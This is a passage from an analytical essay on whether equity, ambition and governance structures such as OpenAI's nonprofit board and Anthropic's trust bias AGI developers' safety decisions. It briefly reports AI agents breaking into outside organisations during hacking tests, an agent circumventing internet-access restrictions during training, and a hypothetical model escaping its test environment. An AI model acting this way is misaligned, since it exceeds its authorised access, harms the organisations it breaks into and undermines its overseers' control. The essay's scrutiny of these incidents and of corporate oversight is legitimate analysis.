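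A government's good record with small stakes might not carry over to sole control of AGI, and the country could discover this too late to reverse it. Governments can sell shares or close a public laboratory, but a leader who had used AGI to escape elections and courts would have no reason to give it up. This favours starting with limited forms of state control and expanding them only with the consent of more than one branch of government.

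## Whether a financial stake changes founders' judgement

No government runs an AGI project yet, so founders and executives make the main decisions, and several of them own shares worth tens of billions of dollars. Under Thompson's definition, they have a conflict of interest whether or not the money affects them. The money might lead an honest founder to underestimate the danger, or lead one who judges the danger correctly to accept more risk than the public would.

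### Self-serving bias

People tend to interpret ambiguous evidence in whatever way benefits them, usually without noticing. Psychologists call this self-serving bias. In 1995 the economist Linda Babcock and colleagues gave pairs of people the same file about a real lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. One played the injured motorcyclist and the other played the driver. Each guessed what a judge had awarded, with a bonus for accuracy, so nobody had a reason to lie about the guess. The two then bargained over a settlement. 28% of pairs failed to settle when they learned their roles before reading the file, compared with only 6% when they learned them afterwards.

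The timing suggests that the bias arose while people were reading. A founder always knows her role before she reads a safety report. Suppose her company's new model tries to escape its test environment in 3 runs out of 1,000. That could mean the model is dangerous or the test is faulty. If she wants to launch, she may ask her staff for more proof of danger but accept the first plausible sign of a faulty test. Each request sounds like good scientific practice, and she doesn't have to hide or misstate anything.

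### Losses that fall on other people

A stake can also distort a founder's decision when nobody has made a mistake, because she can lose at most the value of her shares, while the public can lose more.

In an invented example, a founder owns 2% of a $1 trillion company that can launch a new model. A successful launch would add $20 billion to the company's value and $40 billion to public welfare. An accident would destroy the company and cost the public $5 trillion.

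| | If the launch goes well | If there is an accident | Highest acceptable accident risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | Gains $400 million | Loses $20 billion | 2.0% |
| Public | Gains $40 billion | Loses $5 trillion | 0.8% |

Launching pays on average when the probability of an accident, p, is below this limit:

p < gain / (gain + loss)

Launching benefits the founder on average if the risk is below 0.4 / 20.4, or 2.0%, but it benefits the public only if the risk is below 40 / 5,040, or 0.8%. At a risk of 1.5%, the founder gains an average of $94 million by launching, and the public loses an average of $35.6 billion.

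A smaller stake wouldn't change the founder's 2.0% limit, because it would shrink her gain and her loss by the same proportion. But less concern for other people would be enough to stop her from launching. At a risk of 1.5%, a founder with a 2% stake would launch unless she minded a public loss of $1,000 at least as much as losing $2.64 of her own money. For an early employee with a 0.1% stake, the figure is 13 cents.

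Competition widens the gap. If waiting would let a rival take $50 billion of the company's value, the founder compares launching with that loss instead of with standing still, and the highest risk she will accept rises from 2.0% to 6.9%. Self-serving bias widens the gap further. If she honestly believes the risk is half what it really is, she will launch at a true risk of almost 14%.

The example leaves out the founder's conscience, her reputation and her fear of losing everything, and it assumes she survives the accident. But it shows that an honest, well-informed founder could disagree with the public about a launch purely because of who pays for an accident.

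### Evidence from medicine

Nobody has measured how founders' shares affect decisions about AI safety. The closest large body of evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have compared work by people with and without financial ties to a product.

Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* in 2017. The review combined 75 papers that each compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. It expressed the difference as a risk ratio, or how often something happened in the manufacturer-sponsored studies divided by how often it happened in the others.

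Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). So if 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, and their conclusions matched their own results less often.

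Weak methods didn't explain the difference. On most standard checks, such as whether researchers assigned patients to treatments fairly, the reviewers found no difference between sponsored studies and the others. Sponsored studies did better at blinding, which means keeping patients and researchers from knowing who received which treatment.

Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists forms of influence that such checks may miss, including how a sponsor frames the question, analyses the data and presents the conclusions. For example, a company can run a trial perfectly but test its drug against a weak dose of a competitor's.

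The review's senior author, Lisa Bero, called the evidence of bias definitive, but the review rated that evidence only moderate for the results and low for the conclusions. Manufacturers also choose which drugs to test, and may sponsor more trials of drugs that work.

Studies of payments to doctors are closer to a founder's case, because the money goes to the person who makes the decision. In 2016 Colette DeJong and colleagues examined how about 280,000 American doctors prescribed four brand-name drugs. Nearly all the payments were meals, worth less than $20 on average. Doctors who had accepted a single meal had 18% higher odds of choosing the promoted cholesterol drug over its competitors, and more than double the odds of choosing the promoted antidepressant. A 2021 review by Aaron Mitchell and colleagues covered 36 studies of payments and prescribing. Thirty found a positive association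 in every analysis, and the other six had mixed results.

Because drug companies may simply buy meals for doctors who already like their products, Colleen Carey, Ethan Lieber and Sarah Miller followed the same doctors over time. They reported in 2021 that doctors prescribed more of a company's drug in the months just after a payment, though their prescribing hadn't been diverging from that of unpaid doctors beforehand. But the change made little difference to the quality of treatment, and when a drug's patent expired, doctors who had taken the company's money switched their patients to cheaper copies as fast as other doctors did.

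In a survey of 105 trainee doctors that Michael Steinman and colleagues published in 2001, 61% said that contact with drug companies didn't influence their own prescribing, but only 16% believed the same of other doctors. A founder's sincere belief that money doesn't affect her judgement is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't.

The finding about sponsored trials probably applies best to AI, because companies design many of the safety tests for their own models, decide which results count as failures and write the reports. A technically excellent test can still favour the company if it leaves out the question most likely to delay a launch.

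We can't use the medical evidence to estimate how much a stake changes a founder's judgement. A founder's stake is over a billion times the price of a doctor's lunch, but a doctor loses nothing if the drug turns out badly, while a founder could lose a fortune. The evidence is also weakest on whether people with a stake play down harm, the question that matters most for AGI. Only four papers in the Cochrane review compared findings about harm. The confidence interval for the risk ratio ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsored studies could have been anywhere from about a third less likely to nearly three times as likely as other studies to report favourable findings on safety.

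### What OpenAI's leaders own

Elon Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, for abandoning the nonprofit he had helped to fund. He lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late, as Gold and Delouya report in *Musk loses case against OpenAI*. Much of what the public knows about the defendants' finances came from the trial.

Brockman testified that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had put none of his own money into OpenAI, according to AP's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, read from the journal Brockman kept in 2017, while the founders were arguing about whether to create a for-profit company. "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Brockman had written. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Molo asked Brockman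 why he hadn't given most of the money to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.

In another diary entry, Brockman wrote that it would be "morally bankrupt" to turn OpenAI into a for-profit company without Musk. Swift (2026), in *Diary of OpenAI co-founder threatens trouble in looming US trial against Musk*, expected the diary to be a major problem for the defence.

Brockman told the court that he had been thinking about voting Musk off the board. He believed this would have served OpenAI's mission but made it "hard to look at yourself in the mirror", according to *OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company's For-Profit Pivot*. In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI accused Musk of cherry-picking passages that mean something different in context.

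The journal is good evidence that Brockman was thinking about his own wealth while he helped to decide what kind of organisation OpenAI should be. It doesn't show that he would have decided otherwise without the prospect of wealth. OpenAI needed far more money than donors were offering, and Musk himself had at times pushed for a for-profit company. The entries concern OpenAI's structure and Musk's place in it, so they are weak evidence of how Brockman weighs the dangers of a model.

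Altman's position is unusual because he owns no OpenAI shares directly and has only a tiny indirect interest through an old investment. His wealth comes from other companies, some of which do business with OpenAI. A document shown in court listed his holdings in nine such companies at the end of 2025, worth more than $2 billion in total, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). The largest holding was $1.7 billion in Helion, which is trying to build a fusion power plant and has no revenue yet. He also held $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on drugs against ageing.

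Altman asked OpenAI's board to explore a deal with Helion in late 2022 and vouched for it. The two companies signed an energy agreement in 2024, and Altman testified that he was "recused from it on both sides". He left Helion's board in March 2026 while the companies were discussing a larger deal.

Sam Altman also negotiated OpenAI's 2024 agreement to use content from Reddit, in which he held shares worth more than $600 million when it listed that year. GeekWire reports that the deal was worth $200 million and that Altman said the board asked him to take part because he knew the most about the dispute behind it. He said other people were in the room and the board was to approve the final terms.

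Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) quotes Altman telling the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Ten Republican state attorneys general have asked the US financial regulator to examine his conduct, and a committee of the House of Representatives has asked how OpenAI handles conflicts of interest.

These conflicts vary widely in size. OpenAI has a $10 billion computing deal with the chipmaker Cerebras, but Altman's stake in Cerebras is worth only $3.2 million, less than a thousandth of his estimated $4 billion fortune. His stake in Helion makes up over 40% of that fortune. Altman stepped out of the final negotiations with Helion, but that doesn't cancel the effect of having recommended the company. Helion would also benefit if OpenAI needed much more electricity, so Altman has some financial reason to favour rapid expansion even though he owns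 no OpenAI shares.

### Anthropic's founders and staff

Sloan's *Anthropic founders' combined wealth jumps to $166 bn after record IPO* reports that Anthropic's seven founders each own about 1.3% of the company, counting all the shares that options and other rights could create. Each stake was worth about $24 billion after the first day of trading, slightly more than the stake in the invented example. Each founder sold about $280 million of shares in the offering and can't sell the rest for up to a year.

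The people who might challenge a founder's judgement also own shares. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, values the options and other stock awards held by Anthropic's employees at more than $270 billion at the first day's closing price. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 of the company's around 5,300 employees hold more than $10 million each, and that 600 early employees hold more than $100 million. At OpenAI's London office, the average employee received stock worth over £1.5 million in 2025, nearly twice the average salary there, according to Dagens PS' *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var* (2026).

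Shared ownership can help by giving staff a reason to point out problems that would hurt the company. But when the company's interests differ from the public's, most of the colleagues a founder could ask for a second opinion are shareholders too.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

A stake can also stop people from criticising their company. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the part of their stake they had already earned. The agreement also forbade anyone who signed it from revealing that it existed.

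The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly. He refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, though he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. A colleague who shared his doubts but had a mortgage to pay might well have signed, and the public would not have heard them.

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he hadn't known about the provision, should have known, and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to cancel equity. His signature made him responsible for the terms, though it doesn't prove that he knew about them, because executives sign many documents they haven't read closely. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the promise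 not to criticise it, and Kokotajlo kept his stake.

The episode is the clearest documented case of equity at an AI company working against the public's interest in safety information. That is true whatever anyone's motives were. OpenAI never carried out the threat, but it could still keep people quiet because they had no way of knowing that OpenAI wouldn't act on it.

Equity may influence current employees too. In November 2023, more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave unless Altman returned. His dismissal had put in doubt a planned sale of employees' shares, which valued the company at about $86 billion. Many employees were also loyal to him or angry at the board's failure to explain the dismissal, so nobody can say how many would have threatened to leave without the money at stake.

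### Promises and pauses in 2026

From 2023, Anthropic's policy committed it to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards for a more capable model, a promise that set it apart from its competitors. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

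A founder who cared only about her shares would have made the same change, because the promise could have forced Anthropic to stop while OpenAI took its customers. But someone who owned no shares and believed the replaceability argument could have made it too. That same week, Anthropic was resisting the Pentagon, although Hegseth had threatened measures that could drive away many of its business customers. That refusal is hard to explain as an attempt to protect the share price, though it may have helped the company's reputation with other customers and its own staff.

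Later in the year both companies gave up development time. In July OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during tests. The company announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

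In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. The model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

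Shelving a finished model costs more than changing a policy document, so it is better evidence that OpenAI's leaders will give up money for safety. It is unclear how much money they gave up. thezvi was already expecting a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, when he reviewed Anthropic's prospectus. If it arrives within a few months, OpenAI may have lost little more than one season's sales.

A company focused entirely on profit might also have shelved the model. Businesses don't want to buy an agent that ignores their instructions, and OpenAI could have faced lawsuits from anyone the model harmed. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large to insure, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

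Liability makes companies more careful about accidents they could afford to pay for. It does much less to make them careful about the largest ones, because a company can't pay out more than it has. In the invented example, a court could order the company to pay the public's full loss of $5 trillion, but the founder would still lose only her $20 billion.

Public pressure may have mattered too. WOKV's *Who is Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic?* attributes growing public concern about catastrophic risk partly to Anthropic's security incidents and Coxon's resignation. Each of the training pauses followed an incident that the company had disclosed or would soon have to explain. The pauses may still have been sincere, but they are a poor guide to what either company would do about a danger that only its own staff could see.

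Comparing the two chief executives is another way to test how much equity matters. Amodei owns about $24 billion of Anthropic, and Altman owns almost none of OpenAI. If founders' shares were the main cause of risky decisions, OpenAI should have been the more cautious company, but it hasn't obviously been. Both companies raced to release more capable models, both had agents break into other organisations, and both paused afterwards. The comparison is only weak evidence, because Brockman and OpenAI's staff and investors own large stakes in OpenAI, and the companies differ in many other ways. It does suggest that a chief executive without shares is still under heavy pressure from investors and competitors.

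Anthropic's listing will be a harder test. On the first day of trading, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote, in a message reported by Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He made no exception for the case where competitors keep going. That is hard to reconcile with the February policy, and with thezvi's reading of the prospectus, which is that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does.

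Altman made a similar promise before any listing, telling Vanity Fair that OpenAI would put its mission ahead of its share price even if the price fell a lot (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*). He had already ruled out a listing in 2026, saying that work on AI safety needed to get further first. OpenAI has since struggled to raise as much as it wanted from private investors, so it may also have had commercial reasons to wait.

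### Pride, ambition and power

Money is only one of the secondary interests in Thompson's definition. In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (Olah, 2026), delivered at the Vatican's presentation of the encyclical on 25 May 2026, Olah said that every leading AI company, including his own, works under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing. He listed the need to stay commercially viable and at the frontier of research, geopolitical pressure, and "the older, plainer pressures of pride and ambition". He said that even people who sincerely intend to do right "will always be influenced by those incentives".

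Olah had no obvious reason to exaggerate a weakness in his own company, although admitting one can make a company seem more trustworthy. He didn't mention the founders' personal wealth or point to any decision that these pressures had changed. His proposed remedy was critics who aren't subject to the same incentives.

Altman says he is no longer motivated by money. When Vanity Fair asked whether he did the job for power, he said that "would be closer to true", and added that he wanted to do the most interesting and important work in the world and to leave a mark. During the negotiations over OpenAI's structure, Brockman and another co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, had asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how it affected his political goals. Altman testified that he had been thinking of running for governor of California, according to The Mendocino Voice.

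The ambition to be first could affect a founder's decision to launch AGI as much as shares do. A founder who waits and comes second will probably miss the place in the history books that goes to whoever builds it first. The scientists whom Rotblat questioned at Los Alamos had no financial stake in the bomb, and most of them stayed because they were curious. If AGI's builders are like them, taking away the builders' equity would remove one source of bias but leave another strong one.

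Thompson thought rules should concentrate on money, even if it wasn't the worst secondary interest, because outsiders can measure and remove it more easily than the desire for fame. That is a sensible reason to start with founders' shares, but giving them up doesn't by itself make a founder impartial.

### Whether shares make founders more careful

Many investors would argue that a financial stake makes founders more careful. A founder who can't sell for years loses most of her wealth if the company fails, so she has a strong reason to prevent accidents, while an executive on a salary can take a risk and move to another job. Altman has come to regret taking no equity, partly because it was, in his words, a "big trust-destroying thing". According to NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?*, he said at a conference in New York that he should have followed Brockman's advice to take shares.

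The argument is stronger than the invented example suggests, because the example treats every dollar as equally valuable. Losing her last $20 billion would hurt the founder far more than 50 separate gains of $400 million would please her. Economists often represent this with a logarithm, which means that each doubling of wealth matters equally. Suppose the founder also has $280 million outside the company, about what each Anthropic founder raised in the offering. The highest accident risk she would accept, p, then solves this equation, with her wealth in billions of dollars:

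p × ln(20.28 / 0.28) = (1 − p) × ln(20.68 / 20.28)

The answer is about 0.45%, which is stricter than the public's limit of 0.8%. On these assumptions, the founder would be too cautious.

But her caution comes from having almost all her money in one company. If she sold half her shares and kept the cash, her limit would rise to about 1.4%, because she would still be very rich after an accident. Selling some of her shares could make a founder more willing to gamble, though if she sold all of them she would have no financial reason to launch. Sloan reports that Anthropic's founders keep their 50.1% of the votes as long as they collectively hold at least 2% of the Class A shares they owned at the listing. That 2% was worth about $3.3 billion among the seven of them at the first day's closing price. Once their lock-up ends, they could sell nearly everything and still control most shareholder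 votes, with much less to lose from an accident.

A large stake may not prevent a disaster, because it gives people a reason to avoid the risks they see but doesn't help them see the risks. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz studied American banks in the 2008 financial crisis and found no evidence that banks did better when their chief executives' interests were more closely aligned with shareholders'. Some results suggested that these banks did worse. The chief executives mostly hadn't sold their shares beforehand and lost enormous sums, which suggests that they hadn't understood the danger.

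Bankers had also taken a lot of money out of their firms before the crash. Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann calculated that between 2000 and 2008 the top five executives at Bear Stearns received about $1.4 billion from bonuses and share sales, and those at Lehman Brothers received about $1 billion. The executives would have been richer if the firms had not collapsed, but they had little reason to fear poverty.

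Even a founder whose entire fortune was locked up in the company would be protecting the company rather than the public. The two interests match when an accident would ruin the company, but they differ when the harm is gradual, hard to trace or shared with competitors. If AI from several companies slowly put millions of people out of work, each founder's shares might rise the whole time.

### Measuring the effect of a stake

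An experiment could separate the effect of owning shares from that of expertise. Researchers could give the same safety reports, with the company's name removed, to AI specialists who own shares in the developer and to equally qualified specialists who don't. Some reports would describe models that later caused trouble. If the shareholders rated these models as safer than the other specialists did, and the gap shrank when the shareholders believed the model was a competitor's, self-serving bias would be the likely explanation. Anthropic and OpenAI have enough staff to run such a study. However, people may judge a test case more carefully than a real launch that affects their own money.

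Researchers could test whether a financial stake affects real decisions by looking at what companies do around the dates when staff can sell their shares. Employees often receive shares on a schedule fixed years in advance, so these dates don't depend on how safe the latest model is. Alex Edmans, Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen used this method on chief executives of ordinary American companies and reported in 2017 that growth in research and investment spending fell around the time the executives' shares vested. Researchers could check whether AI companies shorten safety tests or relax their limits around similar dates. Anthropic's staff can start selling within six months of the listing and its founders within a year, so researchers could first do this in 2027. But an AI company launches only a few major models a year, so several years might pass before any pattern was clear.

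Internal records may reveal more. If a company wrote down in advance which test results would stop a launch, investigators could see whether it changed those criteria after a model failed, and how close the company was to a share sale at the time. The journal and emails in Musk's lawsuit became public only because a court ordered OpenAI to produce them.

The most persuasive evidence that founders can resist their financial interests would be a long, expensive delay while competitors kept going, if no incident, regulator or customer had forced it.

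## Whether charters, nonprofit boards and trusts can bind a company to its mission

Founders who suspect that money or ambition will sway them can give someone else the power to overrule them. OpenAI gave that power to a nonprofit board, and Anthropic gave it to a trust. DeepMind's founders spent years trying to get something similar from Google. OpenAI is the best test because its board once used that power against the chief executive.

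### OpenAI's nonprofit and its capped-profit company

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its certificate of incorporation said its technology would benefit the public and that it would seek to release the technology as open source "when applicable". A 2020 amendment changed the stated purpose to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and ruled out "the private gain of any person". Donors gave $130.5 million, including $38 million from Musk.

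By 2019 OpenAI's leaders wanted billions of dollars for computing power, so they created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. They capped investors' returns and added other safeguards, which *Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues, 2025) describes. Investors and employees signed agreements that the company's charter came first, even if that cost them their whole stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could own stakes, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The nonprofit would govern any AGI the company built. In May 2023 Altman told Congress that this structure kept OpenAI focused on its long-term mission.

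Six months later the board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid. No shareholder had the legal power to reverse the decision. But Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and nearly all the staff threatened to go. If they had left, the directors would have controlled a company with hardly any researchers. The board took Altman back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, their replacements came mostly from the top of government and the technology industry, whereas the old directors had focused on AI safety.

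A former director said the board had wanted to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. A law firm that later reviewed the dismissal for the new board concluded that trust between Altman and the directors had broken down, and that worries about product safety were not the cause. The episode is therefore strong evidence about who held power at OpenAI but weaker evidence about how a safety dispute would end, because the staff might have sided with a board that showed them proof of a dangerous model.

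### The open letter and OpenAI's reply

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the for-profit company. That company would become a public benefit corporation and run the business, while the nonprofit would own shares in it and pay for charitable work in health, education and science.

Hedley and nine other former OpenAI employees signed *Not for Private Gain* in April 2025, as did the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart, Joseph Stiglitz and Geoffrey Hinton. The signatories asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. They argued that OpenAI's legal purpose is to make sure AGI benefits everyone, whoever builds it, and that a change that merely helps OpenAI compete doesn't serve that purpose. The nonprofit's control over a leading AI company does, they said, and no sum of money could buy the nonprofit as much influence again. They compared the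 plan to a charity for the safe use of nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works.

They also worried about enforcement. State attorneys general can sue a nonprofit's directors for neglecting its purpose. Under the proposal, only the new company's shareholders would have been able to sue over how it balanced profit and purpose, and they would usually want more profit.

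OpenAI defended the change by pointing out that its competitors could offer investors and staff ordinary shares. Some investors in its latest funding rounds had also insisted on a right to withdraw, or to get their money back with interest, if OpenAI failed to simplify its structure. Hedley and colleagues replied that this might justify removing the caps on profit, but that OpenAI had never explained why the nonprofit also had to give up control. Later events support them, since OpenAI removed the caps but left the nonprofit in control, and by March 2026 investors valued it at $852 billion.

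In May 2025, after pressure from both attorneys general, OpenAI gave up its plan to end nonprofit control. It still defended itself that month against a separate petition by nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations. In a letter to California, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), it accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

OpenAI's revised restructuring closed on 28 October. Taylor (2025), the chairman of its board, made the company's case in *Built to benefit everyone*. He wrote that the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, had kept control and held shares worth about $130 billion. It would begin with a $25 billion programme on curing diseases and protecting society from the risks of AI, and could give away more as OpenAI earned more.

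Whether the nonprofit gained financially depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Before the change, everything above the investors' caps belonged to the nonprofit. Suppose, as an invented figure, that the caps added up to $1 trillion, and ignore any other claims the nonprofit had. If V is the total value OpenAI creates for its owners, in trillions of dollars, a 26% shareholding is worth more than the old arrangement as long as:

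0.26V > V − 1

The nonprofit's shares are worth more than its claim under the old profit caps if OpenAI is worth less than about $1.35 trillion. At $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps, and its shares would be worth $260 billion. At $10 trillion, it would have received $9 trillion, and its shares would be worth $2.6 trillion. It also has a warrant for more shares, but only if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The exchange was good for the nonprofit if OpenAI becomes a very large ordinary company, but bad if AGI creates wealth on the scale OpenAI's founders predicted, which is the outcome the caps were designed for.

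### What the attorneys general required

The attorneys general of California and Delaware each set conditions for allowing OpenAI's restructuring. California's are in a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI (California Attorney General, 2025), and Delaware's are in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025).

A special class of stock, called Class N, gives the Foundation the sole power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell the main assets or issue other shares that vote in board elections. Anthropic's non-voting stock is also called Class N, but it is unrelated.

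On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the Foundation's board can halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can attend the company's board meetings but cannot be a member of that board.

| | From 2019 | Proposed in 2024 | Since October 2025 |
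|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | Nonprofit's board | New company's board | Foundation, through its power over the company's board |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Caps reportedly removed | No caps |
| Weight of the mission | Above profit | Balanced against profit | Above profit on safety and security; balanced against it elsewhere |
| Attorneys general's power | Over the nonprofit and, through it, the business | Over a nonprofit that no longer ran the business | Over the Foundation, plus the signed conditions |

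The attorneys general preserved the most important safeguard in the letter, but their conditions have gaps. The line between safety and business is hard to draw. Launching a model in March instead of June, for example, is both a safety decision and a business decision, and the directors who classify it also decide how much weight to give profit.

Those directors mostly supervise themselves. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists eight members of the Foundation's board, including Altman, and seven of them also joined the company's board when the restructuring closed. OpenAI had a year to take one of the seven off the company's board, which would still leave six on both. If the company's board neglected the mission, most of the people with the power to replace it would have to replace themselves. California addressed this overlap with annual training on the directors' duties, given partly by the company's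 own compliance officer.

The Foundation may also give up its Class N stock and so lose control of the company. OpenAI must warn California at least 21 days before the Foundation consents to a change of control, but the memorandum gives the attorney general no veto, so he would have to go to court within three weeks to block the change.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes a critic named Weissman, who calls the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there is no evidence that it ever imposed its values on the business. The board arguably tried to when it dismissed Altman, but it failed. Unlike the old board, the signed conditions are backed by an outside official who can ask a San Francisco court to hold OpenAI to them. In Delaware, a state of about a million people, the elected attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and Kathy Jennings's office says that in OpenAI's case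 these are all of humanity.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued OpenAI to enforce its original purpose. He argued that he had given $38 million to a charity and that Altman and Brockman had turned it into a business that made them rich. The *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* lists claims of breach of charitable trust, constructive fraud, promissory fraud and unjust enrichment. He wanted the court to return more than $130 billion to the nonprofit, remove both men and undo the restructuring.

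In March 2025 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to block the restructuring because it was "a toss-up" whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. In January 2026 she still thought the evidence unclear but sent the claim to trial, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports.

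During the three-week trial, OpenAI's lawyers said that Musk's donations came with no promise that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. John Coates, a Harvard law professor, testified that the for-profit company had generated about $200 billion in value for the nonprofit, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

On 18 May the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The law gave him two or three years, depending on the claim, and International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates as August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022. Any harm he sued over had to have happened after the cut-off date for that claim. Gold and Delouya report that the jury thought he knew what OpenAI was doing as early as 2021. The verdict was advisory, so the judge could have rejected it, but she adopted it.

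Musk lost because he sued too late. Under the verdict form, jurors had to stop once they found a claim out of time, as Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026) explains. They never decided whether OpenAI had held his money in trust, whether it had breached that trust, or whether Microsoft had helped. Coates's figure also went untested. OpenAI therefore won without a court approving its conversion from a charity into a business.

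Musk promised to appeal and, the day after the verdict, asked the judge for a separate final judgment on these claims. He needs one because other parts of the lawsuit are unfinished, and a party can't normally appeal until the whole case is over. When Mondaq reviewed the case after the August 2026 filings, the judge had not granted the request and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. His company xAI has a separate appeal against OpenAI over trade secrets. Musk and xAI are also still pursuing claims that OpenAI and Microsoft restricted competition. A mediator is trying to settle the whole dispute, and a settlement would leave the question about the charity unanswered.

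Musk lost because he sued too late, but a suit by California would not necessarily fail for that reason. The state's attorney general generally has ten years to sue over the misuse of charitable assets, and he reserved his rights when he signed the memorandum.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has no nonprofit parent. Its founders instead created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, which has the same purpose as the company and the power to eventually elect a majority of the company's directors.

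Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees: Jason Matheny, who runs the research organisation RAND; Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher; and Kanika Bahl, Neil Buddy Shah and Zach Robinson, who ran charities. Several had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Matheny and Christiano soon left, and for a time nobody replaced them. Later trustees include Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge.

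The trust gained its power in stages, as time passed and Anthropic raised more money. In 2024 it chose its first director, Jay Kreps, who runs the data company Confluent. By April 2026 it had filled its other three seats with Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former Microsoft and White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. All four are experienced executives, but none made his name in AI safety. In that respect they resemble the directors who joined OpenAI after its crisis.

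The trustees can replace a director who neglects the mission, but it is less clear who would act if the trustees neglected it themselves. An ordinary trust has beneficiaries who can sue, whereas a trust created for a purpose has none. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, Anthropic's lawyers say that the company and groups of long-standing shareholders can enforce the trust agreement. Shareholders might well sue trustees for costing them money, but they have little reason to sue over something dangerous that is also profitable.

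Anthropic explained in 2023 that most changes to the trust need the trustees' agreement, but that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could alter the trust and its powers without it. The required majority rises as the trust's power grows. Anthropic described this as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong, and a trust that nobody could correct would be risky. But it also allows shareholders, whom the trust is supposed to restrain, to remove that restraint if enough of them agree.

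If the founders' 50.1% of the votes counts towards the supermajority, neither they nor outside investors can abolish the trust without the other group's support. The trust would then be fairly safe from a campaign by outside investors alone. It would be in most danger, and the public would most need it, when founders and investors wanted the same thing, such as an early release of a profitable model.

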